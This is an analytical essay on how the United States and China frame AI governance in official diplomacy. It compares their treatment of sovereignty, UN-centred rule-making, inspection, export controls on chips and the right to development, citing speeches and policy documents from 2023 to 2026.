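# How the United States and China frame AI governance in official diplomacy

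## Framings, and the official documents that carry them

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, international agreements and institutions through which governments and others steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, officially describe its purpose differently. American officials talk about a race, national security, and the spread of American technology and values. Chinese officials talk about sovereignty, every state's equal right to develop AI, and a system of rules centred on the United Nations. Both governments use these framings at AI summits, in the UN General Assembly and in talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

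Each vocabulary carries a framing, in the sense defined by the American communication scholar Robert Entman in *Framing* (1993). A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them easier to notice and remember. The selection can define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, and a frame need not do all four.

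Selection can matter a good deal even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to plan for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same two programmes were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option. But Entman also warns that a frame in a text may not affect its readers, who bring their own mental categories to it. Official documents are therefore good evidence of how a government wants others to understand AI governance, but they reveal little about whether anyone has been persuaded.

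### One sentence from each government

The Chinese sentence comes from the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a statement of principles from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that Xi announced on 18 October 2023. In it the government objects to the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to block or interrupt the supply chain that AI developers around the world rely on. The problem is that some countries are being kept from getting what they need to build AI, and the cause is whoever holds the monopolies and imposes the measures. The government does not name a state, though American limits on chip sales are the obvious target. The moral judgement is in the words "coercive" and "unilateral", the second of which is a term of blame in Chinese diplomacy. The remedy, that those responsible should stop, is only implied, but just before this sentence the government calls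 for global collaboration, shared knowledge and AI under open-source terms.

The American example comes from the part on diplomacy in America's AI Action Plan, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House writes that "the distribution and diffusion of American technology" will keep strategic rivals from "making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology". This frames dependence as the problem, the rivals who would create it as the cause, and exporting American AI as the remedy. The words "allies" and "adversary" express the judgement.

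The Chinese and American framings differ in tone, but both express a real worry about depending on another country's technology. The strong form of the Chinese case is that if AI is a general-purpose technology that poorer countries need for growth, a state able to cut them off has a veto over their development. The United States can argue just as strongly that advanced computing also produces military power, so a country that builds its economy on an adversary's hardware and models has given that adversary leverage in a crisis.

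Entman counts omissions as part of a frame. The Chinese sentence omits the security reasons a state might have for restricting exports, and the American one omits the possibility that an ally might not want to depend on American technology either. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) made the second point soon after the plan came out, arguing that countries worried about limits to their sovereignty may find freely downloadable Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider.

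### How much a text can prove

The conclusions a reader can draw from an official text depend on who had to agree to its wording. Both sentences above come from unilateral statements, which a government writes alone. Because the other side could not remove any wording, such statements are the best evidence of the framing a government prefers, but very weak evidence of what it would accept or do.

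A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, not agreed with the other side. The United States and China each published their own for the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and the accounts differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose title announces "Historic Deals with China", gives a figure of more than $17 billion a year in farm purchases, which China has not confirmed, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The White House also named rare earths, while China's main readout did not, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst whom Michigan Public interviewed, thought the inconsistencies minor. Still, a claim in one readout is one party's claim about what both parties did, and it becomes much stronger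 when the other side repeats it. For example, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, first mentioned the summit's plan for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then confirmed it, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported.

A negotiated text is a declaration, resolution or joint statement whose words all its signatories accepted. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution sponsored by China that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Consensus means that no delegation insisted on a vote, which shows, as speeches cannot, that every government could accept the wording. Governments may still accept the same words for different reasons or read them differently. Both presidents endorsed "strategic stability" in Beijing,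 but the CFR commentary argues that they define it differently. Refusals to sign are also evidence, as when the United States did not sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed.

A document's appearance is a poor guide to what kind it is. China's Initiative is a national text annexed to a letter, but a reader could take it for a UN decision because it has a UN document number, A/78/565, and is held in the UN's library. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asks the Secretary-General to circulate it, as any member state may, and the United Nations did so on 30 October. The American plan contains policy recommendations, but AGORA labels it "enacted". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) more accurately files it as an action plan or roadmap.

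### The Chinese documents

The later Chinese documents build on the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, so its first audience was largely the developing world. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, groups the initiative's contents under development, security and governance. The full text has three opening paragraphs and eleven one-paragraph proposals, most of which begin "We should". It has no legal force. Zhang had it circulated under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, from information technology for development to the convention on biological weapons, so it reached diplomats who would not normally read a paper on computing.

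The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) followed in July 2024. It came out of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that is also a high-level diplomatic meeting. According to China's State Council (2024), Premier Li Qiang attended the opening and gave a speech. The Declaration's five headings are development, safety, the governance system, public participation, and social well-being. It is worded like a negotiated text ("we agree", "we resolve", "we are committed"), but the published version doesn't list any signatories. Since nobody can tell which governments took on the commitments, it is safest to treat the Declaration as a unilateral statement by the host.

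A year later, the same conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted on 26 July 2025. Its opening paragraph calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Its thirteen points are more practical than those of its predecessors, covering computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for the Global South. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards body ANSI, reports that Li Qiang announced the plan and describes its points as practical steps to implement the 2023 Initiative. Like the Shanghai Declaration, the plan is issued in the name of a meeting and is unsigned.

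The Global Governance Initiative of 1 September 2025 has a confusingly similar name but a much wider subject. Xi proposed it at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic bloc. It is the latest of four such initiatives under Xi, after those on development, security and civilisation. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identifies three defects in existing international institutions: they underrepresent the Global South, their authority has eroded and they deliver too little. It sets out five core concepts: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. AI appears only twice, as a new frontier with governance gaps and as one of six priority areas, but the paper supplies the theory behind the AI texts. Sovereign equality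 is its foremost premise, and the ministry includes unilateral sanctions among the practices that it says have violated international law. In June 2026 the government added a 45-page white paper on the same theme, which Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) interpreted as a sign of global ambition held back by financial restraint.

### The American documents

Under President Joe Biden, from 2021 to 2024, the United States framed AI governance mainly as protecting people from badly built or badly used AI. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five non-binding principles for automated systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, followed in 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Biden's main legal instrument was Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October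 2023, the same day the UN circulated China's Initiative. Its title used the phrase "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" to describe AI, and in March 2024 his diplomats used the same three adjectives in a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and directed his staff to write an action plan. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser, signed the introduction. They begin by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and that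 whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, has fifteen headings, and the second, on infrastructure, has eight. The third, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", has seven and takes up about four of the plan's 23 pages. Its headings cover exports to allies, Chinese influence in international bodies, two sets of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the alignment of allies' controls with American ones, tests of advanced models for national security risks, and biosecurity. Each heading introduces a paragraph or two of argument and then a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", nearly all of which assign a task to a named department. The plan is not law, but agencies have acted on it. The Commerce Department opened its export programme to proposals in October 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's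 AI Action Plan*.

Entman's framing functions show a sharp break between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's officials defined the problem as unsafe or untrustworthy AI and treated federal oversight as part of the remedy. Trump's officials define the problem as the risk that America will lose the AI race, and they treat oversight as a cause, writing that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan also tells the standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

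The plan departs less from Biden-era policy on China itself. It asks the Commerce Department to close gaps in existing controls on chipmaking, which extends a policy the Trump administration inherited. It also keeps the Biden-era language of like-minded nations and shared values, although it objects that too many international bodies promote agendas at odds with American ones.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Main audience | Status | Structure |
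|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative (UN document A/78/565) | Xi Jinping; Foreign Ministry | Belt and Road partners, then all UN members | Unilateral statement; no legal force | 3 opening paragraphs, 11 proposals |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | US federal agencies and AI companies | Binding on agencies until 20 Jan 2025 | Directives to agencies |
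| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Governments, industry, researchers | "We agree", but no signatories; no legal force | 5 headings |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump | US federal agencies | Binding on agencies | Directives, including one to write an action plan |
| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | US agencies, companies and voters | Policy recommendations | 3 pillars, 30 headings |
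| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | World AI Conference, Shanghai | "All parties", especially the Global South | Unilateral statement; no legal force | 13 points |
| 1 Sept 2025 | Global Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping; Foreign Ministry | All UN members | Unilateral statement; no legal force | 3 defects, 5 core concepts |

The two action plans of July 2025 came out three days apart, but they serve different purposes. The Chinese plan appeals to other countries and gives no orders to any Chinese ministry, while the American plan is a public work programme for the federal government. Some of the contrast between "dominance" and "global solidarity" comes from this difference, and a fair comparison has to allow for it. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, advises reading China's international conduct in relation to its ambitious domestic goals, which are much less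 prominent in documents written for a UN audience.

### One author and two administrations

The Chinese series effectively has a single author. Xi announced both the AI initiative and the wider Global Governance Initiative, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi credits the wider one to Xi personally in *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative* (2025). Later texts expand on earlier ones. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, a commentary, Cai (2024), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the Shanghai Declaration as an extension of the 2023 principles. The wording supports this, since both texts call for "equal rights, equal opportunities" and "equal rules" for all countries. In 2023 the government wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Three years later, the Communist Party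 newspaper Global Times used the same words to report Xi's request to Trump in Shenzhen, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The word "oppose" appears four times in the official English text of the 2023 Initiative, once in the Shanghai Declaration and not at all in the 2025 Action Plan. Over the same period, China went from supporting "discussions" about creating a UN institution to supporting two named UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. A word count in translation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with China gradually moving from objecting to American policy towards making offers of its own.

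"One author" also describes only the published text, not the process behind it. LeidenAsiaCentre found Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested", with a variety of actors involved, but their arguments mostly stay out of the diplomatic documents. Broad wording also makes the principles in those documents easier to keep constant. The University of Lodz's Centre for Asian Affairs, in *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), argues that Beijing tries to keep the UN discussion on vague principles and non-binding rules and away from surveillance and data governance.

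American wording on AI changes between presidencies and sometimes within one, so any American phrase needs a date. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence", a term that does not appear in the introduction to the AI plan it published fourteen months earlier. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" attempts to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

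Several officials and institutions present each country's framing. For China, Xi sets the position, Li Qiang presents the AI documents in Shanghai, Wang Yi and the Foreign Ministry's spokespeople explain them, the ambassador in New York presents them at the UN, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes the readouts. For the United States, Trump and the White House press operation speak on summits, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit, the plan's three signatories spoke on strategy, and Bessent spoke on the dialogue with China. The Commerce Department communicates mostly through export rules, which do not always match the president's tone. On 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access to advanced chips. Three days later, according to China, Trump and Xi pledged greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributed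 the new curbs to divisions within the administration. Washington had not published its own account of the meeting when that report appeared.

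## Sovereignty: non-interference and freedom from global control

Chinese and American officials both appeal to sovereignty when they talk about AI, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions from it. At a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, asked for global rules with the UN in a central role. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke next. He rejected global governance and put his trust in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The next day Ma listed "sovereign equality" first among China's five principles for governing AI.

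In international law, sovereignty covers both a state's authority over its own territory and its legal equality with other states. China uses the term in both senses. The Trump administration mostly uses it to mean that nobody outside the United States may give orders to American developers.

### Non-interference and the UN as the "main channel"

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the basic Chinese wording in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The ministry asks anyone supplying AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The request to obey local law is aimed mainly at companies that sell abroad, while the opposition to intervention is aimed mainly at governments that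 might use AI to influence other countries.

On who should make the rules, the ministry wants consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, was more specific about the place, and called the UN "the main channel in global AI governance". The Initiative and Ma's remarks together give this argument:

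1. States are legally equal, whatever their size or wealth, and each chooses its own laws and social system.
2. AI products cross borders, and a foreign company or government can use them to sway opinion or stir up disorder.
3. So suppliers must obey the law of the country they sell to, and no government may use AI to meddle in another's politics.
4. Some risks are too large for any one country, so states also need common rules.
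5. If a few rich states write those rules, everyone else has to live under rules they had no part in making.
6. All states have a seat at the UN, so that is where they should make the rules.

The argument is respectable, and poorer countries have obvious reasons to like it, but its last step is the weakest. States are most nearly equal in the UN General Assembly, where each has one vote. But in the Security Council, the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto resolutions. When Ma told the Council that its role in AI governance was "indispensable", he was also inviting decisions from a body where China has a veto that most states lack.

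"Main" also leaves room for other institutions. In the same remarks, Ma promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed two months earlier, and said he hoped that it and the UN's new dialogue on AI would reinforce each other.

### Freedom from global control

Sources differ on the wording of Kratsios's central sentence to the Security Council. Axios (2025) and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quote him as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's automatic transcript and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "centralized control in global governance". If he said "in", he objected only to centralised global governance and left room for a looser kind, which "and" would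 rule out.

He settled the matter five months later at the AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI", said Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a text that the White House published. He added that the administration had now said so many times. His two speeches contain an argument with these steps:

1. AI will shape growth, national security and competitiveness, so a country that holds it back pays a high price.
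2. Broad regulation holds it back and protects the companies that are already on top.
3. Broad regulation also gathers power in a few hands, which makes it likelier that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".
4. Different peoples have different needs, so governance "must be local".
5. Therefore no international body should govern AI, and each nation should decide for itself.

The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI a month before Kratsios spoke. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented them to the Council as ways to connect science with policy and give every country a seat at the table, which is far from centralised control. Kratsios's objection to centralised control makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies could become. That worry has some basis, since standards that begin as advice can end up in laws and contracts.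 But his complaint in New Delhi that the UN dialogue had a "general atmosphere of fear" was about its mood rather than its powers.

Power can also become concentrated without any regulator. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the same Council meeting that advanced AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies or countries. He warned governments not to cede "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies". Kratsios's conclusion follows from his premises only if a global regulator is a greater danger than this, which he asserted without comparing the two.

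Trump went further at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", he said, using his abbreviation for super intelligence, and then "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (News, 2026, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*). *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) had reported the same message on 22 September, so he did not improvise it for a Chinese audience.

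Trump justified his position by saying that Americans "just invented SI" and that it was bringing prosperity to people everywhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Interfax-Ukraine reported him as saying that the United States did not want to do anything that could destroy the technology's potential. He also called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He didn't say who would manage them, but if he rules out every form of international regulation, it has to be national governments or the companies themselves.

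Trump's "We won't allow that" is a broader claim than any Kratsios made. It could mean that the United States would prevent other governments from making a treaty, which goes beyond defending its own independence. But Trump may have meant only that the United States would not join one.

### Sovereignty as something to own

In New Delhi, Kratsios also said that "real AI sovereignty" means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people while charting a national destiny, a meaning that has little to do with treaties. He said a country should have infrastructure, data, models and policies within its borders and under its control.

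AI depends on a long chain of products, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and Kratsios thought it "unrealistic for any country" to make all of them. He argued that governments that wait until they can will fall behind, so they should buy the best components now while their own companies develop theirs. This would give them "strategic autonomy" without self-sufficiency. It is good advice for many countries, but it also suits the United States, which has AI to sell.

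*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American think tank Brookings, notes that he carefully tailored his pitch to governments' widespread interest in sovereign AI and did not present the American package as one-size-fits-all. Other governments at the summit used "sovereign" differently. For France it meant autonomy from concentrated technological power, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper, also titled *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron praised India's "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small language models that run on smartphones.

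By June 2026 the State Department had its own phrase, "innovation sovereignty". At a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, defined it as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", by which he meant trying to build and control every layer at home. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he rejected a global governance framework in the same speech. Under Helberg's definition, a country could import nearly all its AI and still count as sovereign.

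### A state that wants binding rules

Several governments want binding international rules on AI of their own free will. In the Security Council debate, Panama's foreign minister said an international regulatory framework was "what we urgently need". Somalia's president asked for clear global standards. Sierra Leone's minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm that could follow when a handful of states and firms hold "such immense power" over everyone else.

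Only a sovereign state can sign a treaty, and a state uses its sovereignty when it accepts a limit in return for others accepting it too. Kratsios's advice in New Delhi leaves little room for this. He told the delegates that they could put their own people first without joining international schemes that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed "national self-determination". If he meant to describe every such effort, a country like Panama would have no acceptable agreement to join, because he would consider rules without force symbolic and rules with force a sacrifice of self-determination.

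Kratsios could answer that he was only giving advice, which any government is free to ignore. That is a fair defense of his own speech, but not of Trump's promise not to "allow" international regulation, if Trump meant it literally. The best American position would be that states may bind themselves as they like and that Washington objects only when their rules apply to American companies without American consent, but neither Kratsios nor Trump made that distinction.

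China would be more receptive to Panama, since it supports a UN framework and has said since 2023 that it would support discussions about a new institution to govern AI. But China's preference for consensus would slow Panama down, because one determined state can block a decision, and large states can do so most easily. Combined with China's gradual approach and respect for policy differences, this means a strict rule would have to be acceptable to Beijing, Washington and everyone else before it could be adopted. Ma spoke of "gradually building" a framework and standards with broad consensus, but did not say that they should be binding.

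### A country that depends on foreign chips and models

Much of the world is closer to having no chip industry or AI models of its own than to being self-sufficient. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18 percent of the world's population but 1 percent of global capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

China's principle would benefit such a country by giving it a supplier that obeys its laws and stays out of its politics. But a government without the engineers to examine a foreign model can't tell whether the supplier is keeping that promise, and the Initiative doesn't name anyone to check. The principle also doesn't prevent the supplier from cutting off supply. The ministry opposes "unilateral coercive measures" in general terms, but China threatened to withhold crucial exports in response to Trump's tariffs,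 as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* notes. Buyers of Chinese AI therefore have reason to consider the risk of losing access to it.

Kratsios presented ownership as the answer to dependence. American companies "build it; it's yours", he said, and he promised encryption that keeps sensitive data under the buyer's control and open-source models that local engineers can adapt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, doubted that these offers amount to sovereignty. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), published as the summit began, argues that partners decide how a system is configured and what rules govern its use, while the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure underneath remain American in origin or under American control.

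Nine months later, in November, Washington supplied an example by limiting remote access to chips. The limits target Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries, many of them full of chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. The owners of these data centres have paid for the chips, but American rules still restrict which customers may rent them. Washington says national security requires this, and a seller may attach conditions. But if the seller can tighten those conditions after the sale, the buyer has less control than "it's yours" suggests.

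Kratsios told the delegates that America wanted to work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards". But *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the executive order behind the export programme as aiming for global adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. If that is the aim, buyers of American chips would also be adopting some American governance.

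A country dependent on foreign AI might benefit more from having two rival suppliers than from adopting either the American or Chinese definition of sovereignty, because it could threaten to switch, at least until one side made exclusivity a condition of sale.

### Censorship, and who gets a say

The most serious criticism of the Chinese version is that it protects censorship. The ministry opposes interference with other countries' "social systems and social order", which in practice protects one-party states as much as democracies. It leaves "disinformation" undefined, so each government decides what counts. Companies that must strictly obey local law must also obey censorship laws. Kratsios did not name China, but he seemed to have it in mind when he told the Security Council that AI could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering" and promised in New Delhi that American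 AI would come "without embedded political orthodoxies". This fits the University of Lodz's finding that Beijing tries to keep surveillance out of UN discussions.

A Chinese diplomat could reasonably reply that the rule against manipulation helps weak states most, because they have the fewest defences against foreign propaganda. Panama's minister complained to the Council about AI being used for such propaganda. The Initiative also lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and calls for privacy protection and an end to discrimination. This reply holds for interference from abroad, but not for harm a government does to its own citizens, because the government that censors also decides what freedom means on its territory. The Initiative does not call for censorship, but it removes the basis for outsiders to object to it.

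The American version of sovereignty has much the same gap. Kratsios offered partners "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control", which leaves a government that buys American AI free to censor with it. He warned of "tyrannical control", but blamed that danger on centralised bureaucracy that claims to act for safety.

Critics of the American version of sovereignty say it denies other countries the control that Washington claims for itself. The figure that best supports them comes from Kratsios, who said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. American companies make the decisions about those platforms, and the American government is best placed to overrule them. If sovereignty means not living under decisions made elsewhere, the users abroad could make the same complaint about the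 United States that Kratsios makes about the UN.

People can choose not to use an American chatbot, and a government that dislikes one can regulate or ban it at home. But this doesn't prevent all harms that cross borders, since a country can ban a model and still suffer a cyberattack that someone launches with it from abroad. Axios wrote in 2025 that if there are AI disasters, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

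A better reply is that giving each state an equal vote does not give people an equal say. Many governments at the UN do not answer to their citizens, and a world body with real authority would let them help decide what American developers can build. Anyone who takes the censorship charge against China seriously has to give this argument some weight. But it is an argument against a particular kind of body. The administration rejects a forum that includes every country, China among them, but it does join international arrangements with partners it chooses. Four days before Trump spoke at APEC, the United States and nine other countries, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

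### Outside inspection

Neither government offers to let foreigners inspect its AI developers. China's Initiative calls for testing according to risk and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it doesn't say who would do the reviewing, and nothing in it gives a foreign state or an international body access to a Chinese laboratory. The UN institution that China is willing to discuss could in theory have inspectors, but the ministry describes its job only as coordinating efforts on development, security and governance.

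The United States comes closer to refusing international inspection, since an international inspectorate would be hard to distinguish from the "centralized control" that Kratsios rejects. He told the Security Council that American national security uses of AI would meet the highest standards of transparency "found in the laws of the United States", which leaves Americans to judge whether those standards are met. The United States does accept voluntary evaluation of companies by outsiders. Six AI companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports, let alone international ones.

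Either government could still accept inspection in a particular deal. Bengio told the Council that serious agreements on AI would have to be verifiable, as nuclear weapons agreements were, because countries may not trust each other. He said researchers are working on ways to verify them in software and hardware. Panama's minister wanted the Council to promote independent auditing of AI systems. Ma and Kratsios both spoke after him, and neither took up the idea.

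## Equal rights to develop AI and the dispute over export controls

Every state, large or small and under any political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in the 2023 Initiative. In the same paragraph the ministry objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It doesn't spell out how the right and the objection are connected, but together they suggest this argument:

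1. Countries need AI for their development.
2. Every country has an equal right to develop, and so an equal right to build and use AI.
3. Advanced AI depends on chips and models that only a few companies make, so a government that stops those companies from selling obstructs the right.
4. Such controls are therefore wrong, at least when one government imposes them alone.

A country without advanced chips can't train a large model, and it can't easily make the chips itself. Countries that are now rich got there partly with technology that others had invented. Samuel Slater, who built America's first successful cotton mill, had learned how the machines worked in England while Britain banned their export. A Chinese official could fairly ask why rich countries should now deny others the same opportunity.

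### The right to development at the UN

The idea of a right to develop is much older than the Initiative. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1. China voted in favour, the United States cast the only vote against, and eight countries, including Britain, Japan and West Germany, abstained.

In the Declaration, which isn't legally binding, the Assembly described development as an inalienable human right and gave states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". American diplomats have long objected that development is a goal rather than a right, that governments reach it mostly through their own policies, and that poorer states could invoke such a right to demand aid or technology from richer ones. But in 1993 Washington joined the consensus at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where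 governments reaffirmed the right to development as universal and inalienable.

The Chinese version gives the right to "all countries", while Article 1 of the 1986 text gives it to "every human person and all peoples". The ministry's wording has some precedent, because the Assembly wrote in the preamble that equality of opportunity for development belongs to nations as well as individuals. But a country can assert its right only against other countries. A Chinese citizen whose government blocks a foreign chatbot would therefore find little help in the equal-rights clause, though she could appeal to the 1986 text, because a person can assert a human right against her own government.

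### Does the right oblige anyone to sell?

A right to do something usually bars others from stopping you but does not require them to help. The right to publish a newspaper, for example, does not oblige anyone to sell you a printing press. The 1986 Declaration's duty to remove obstacles goes a little further, but it falls far short of a duty to sell a particular product to a particular buyer.

China has a better argument, which is that the American government is preventing a sale that both sides want. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, and its former chief executive Jensen Huang was the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Since November 2026, the American government has also been restricting deals in which neither party is American, such as a Malaysian data centre renting computing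 power to a Chinese company.

Still, governments routinely stop willing sellers from selling weapons, and advanced chips are hard to classify because the same chip can have military or civilian uses. The ministry covers military AI in a separate paragraph, where it asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. It does not say whether the equal right to develop AI includes military AI. If the right does include it, China is asking the United States to help equip a rival's armed forces, which few states would accept as a duty. If the right covers only civilian AI, someone has to separate civilian from military use, and the Initiative provides no way to do that.

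China also restricts exports. In April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October it claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It suspended that expansion a month later as part of a truce with Washington. Its restrictions also cover some AI technology. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms, the technology behind TikTok, to its list of technologies that cannot be exported without permission.

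Chinese officials defended the rare earth rules as licensing rather than a ban and promised to approve civilian uses. They also presented China's controls as a response to American ones. Retaliation may justify measures against the United States, but the October rules applied to every country, including those that had done nothing to China. The civilian-use argument is better, but the United States can make the same argument about its own licences.

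Beijing's most careful wording avoids the inconsistency. Three days before the November rule came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had always opposed "the abuse of export control measures" (Global Times, *China opposes abuse of export controls amid reported new US chip restrictions*). Objecting to abuse leaves room for China's own controls, but it gives up the simple claim that withholding technology violates a right and leaves the two governments arguing about which controls are excessive.

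### The American case: adversaries and uses

American officials could accept that everyone has a right to develop AI and still defend the controls. Computing power that trains a model to discover drugs can also train one to find weaknesses in a military network. According to the Brazilian news site iG (2026), which cited the text of the rule, the Commerce Department argues that Chinese companies could rent computing power to train and run models for military and intelligence work, including cyber espionage and weapons development. Washington cannot inspect what a Chinese company does with a chip, and it doubts that one could refuse its government's request for help. It therefore limits what Chinese companies can get, while other countries remain free to buy.

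In the US view, the controls are a narrow exception to a policy of selling American technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States is committed to global adoption of its technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". Developing AI would not by itself be a reason to refuse a licence, because the concern is that an adversary might use the technology against the United States.

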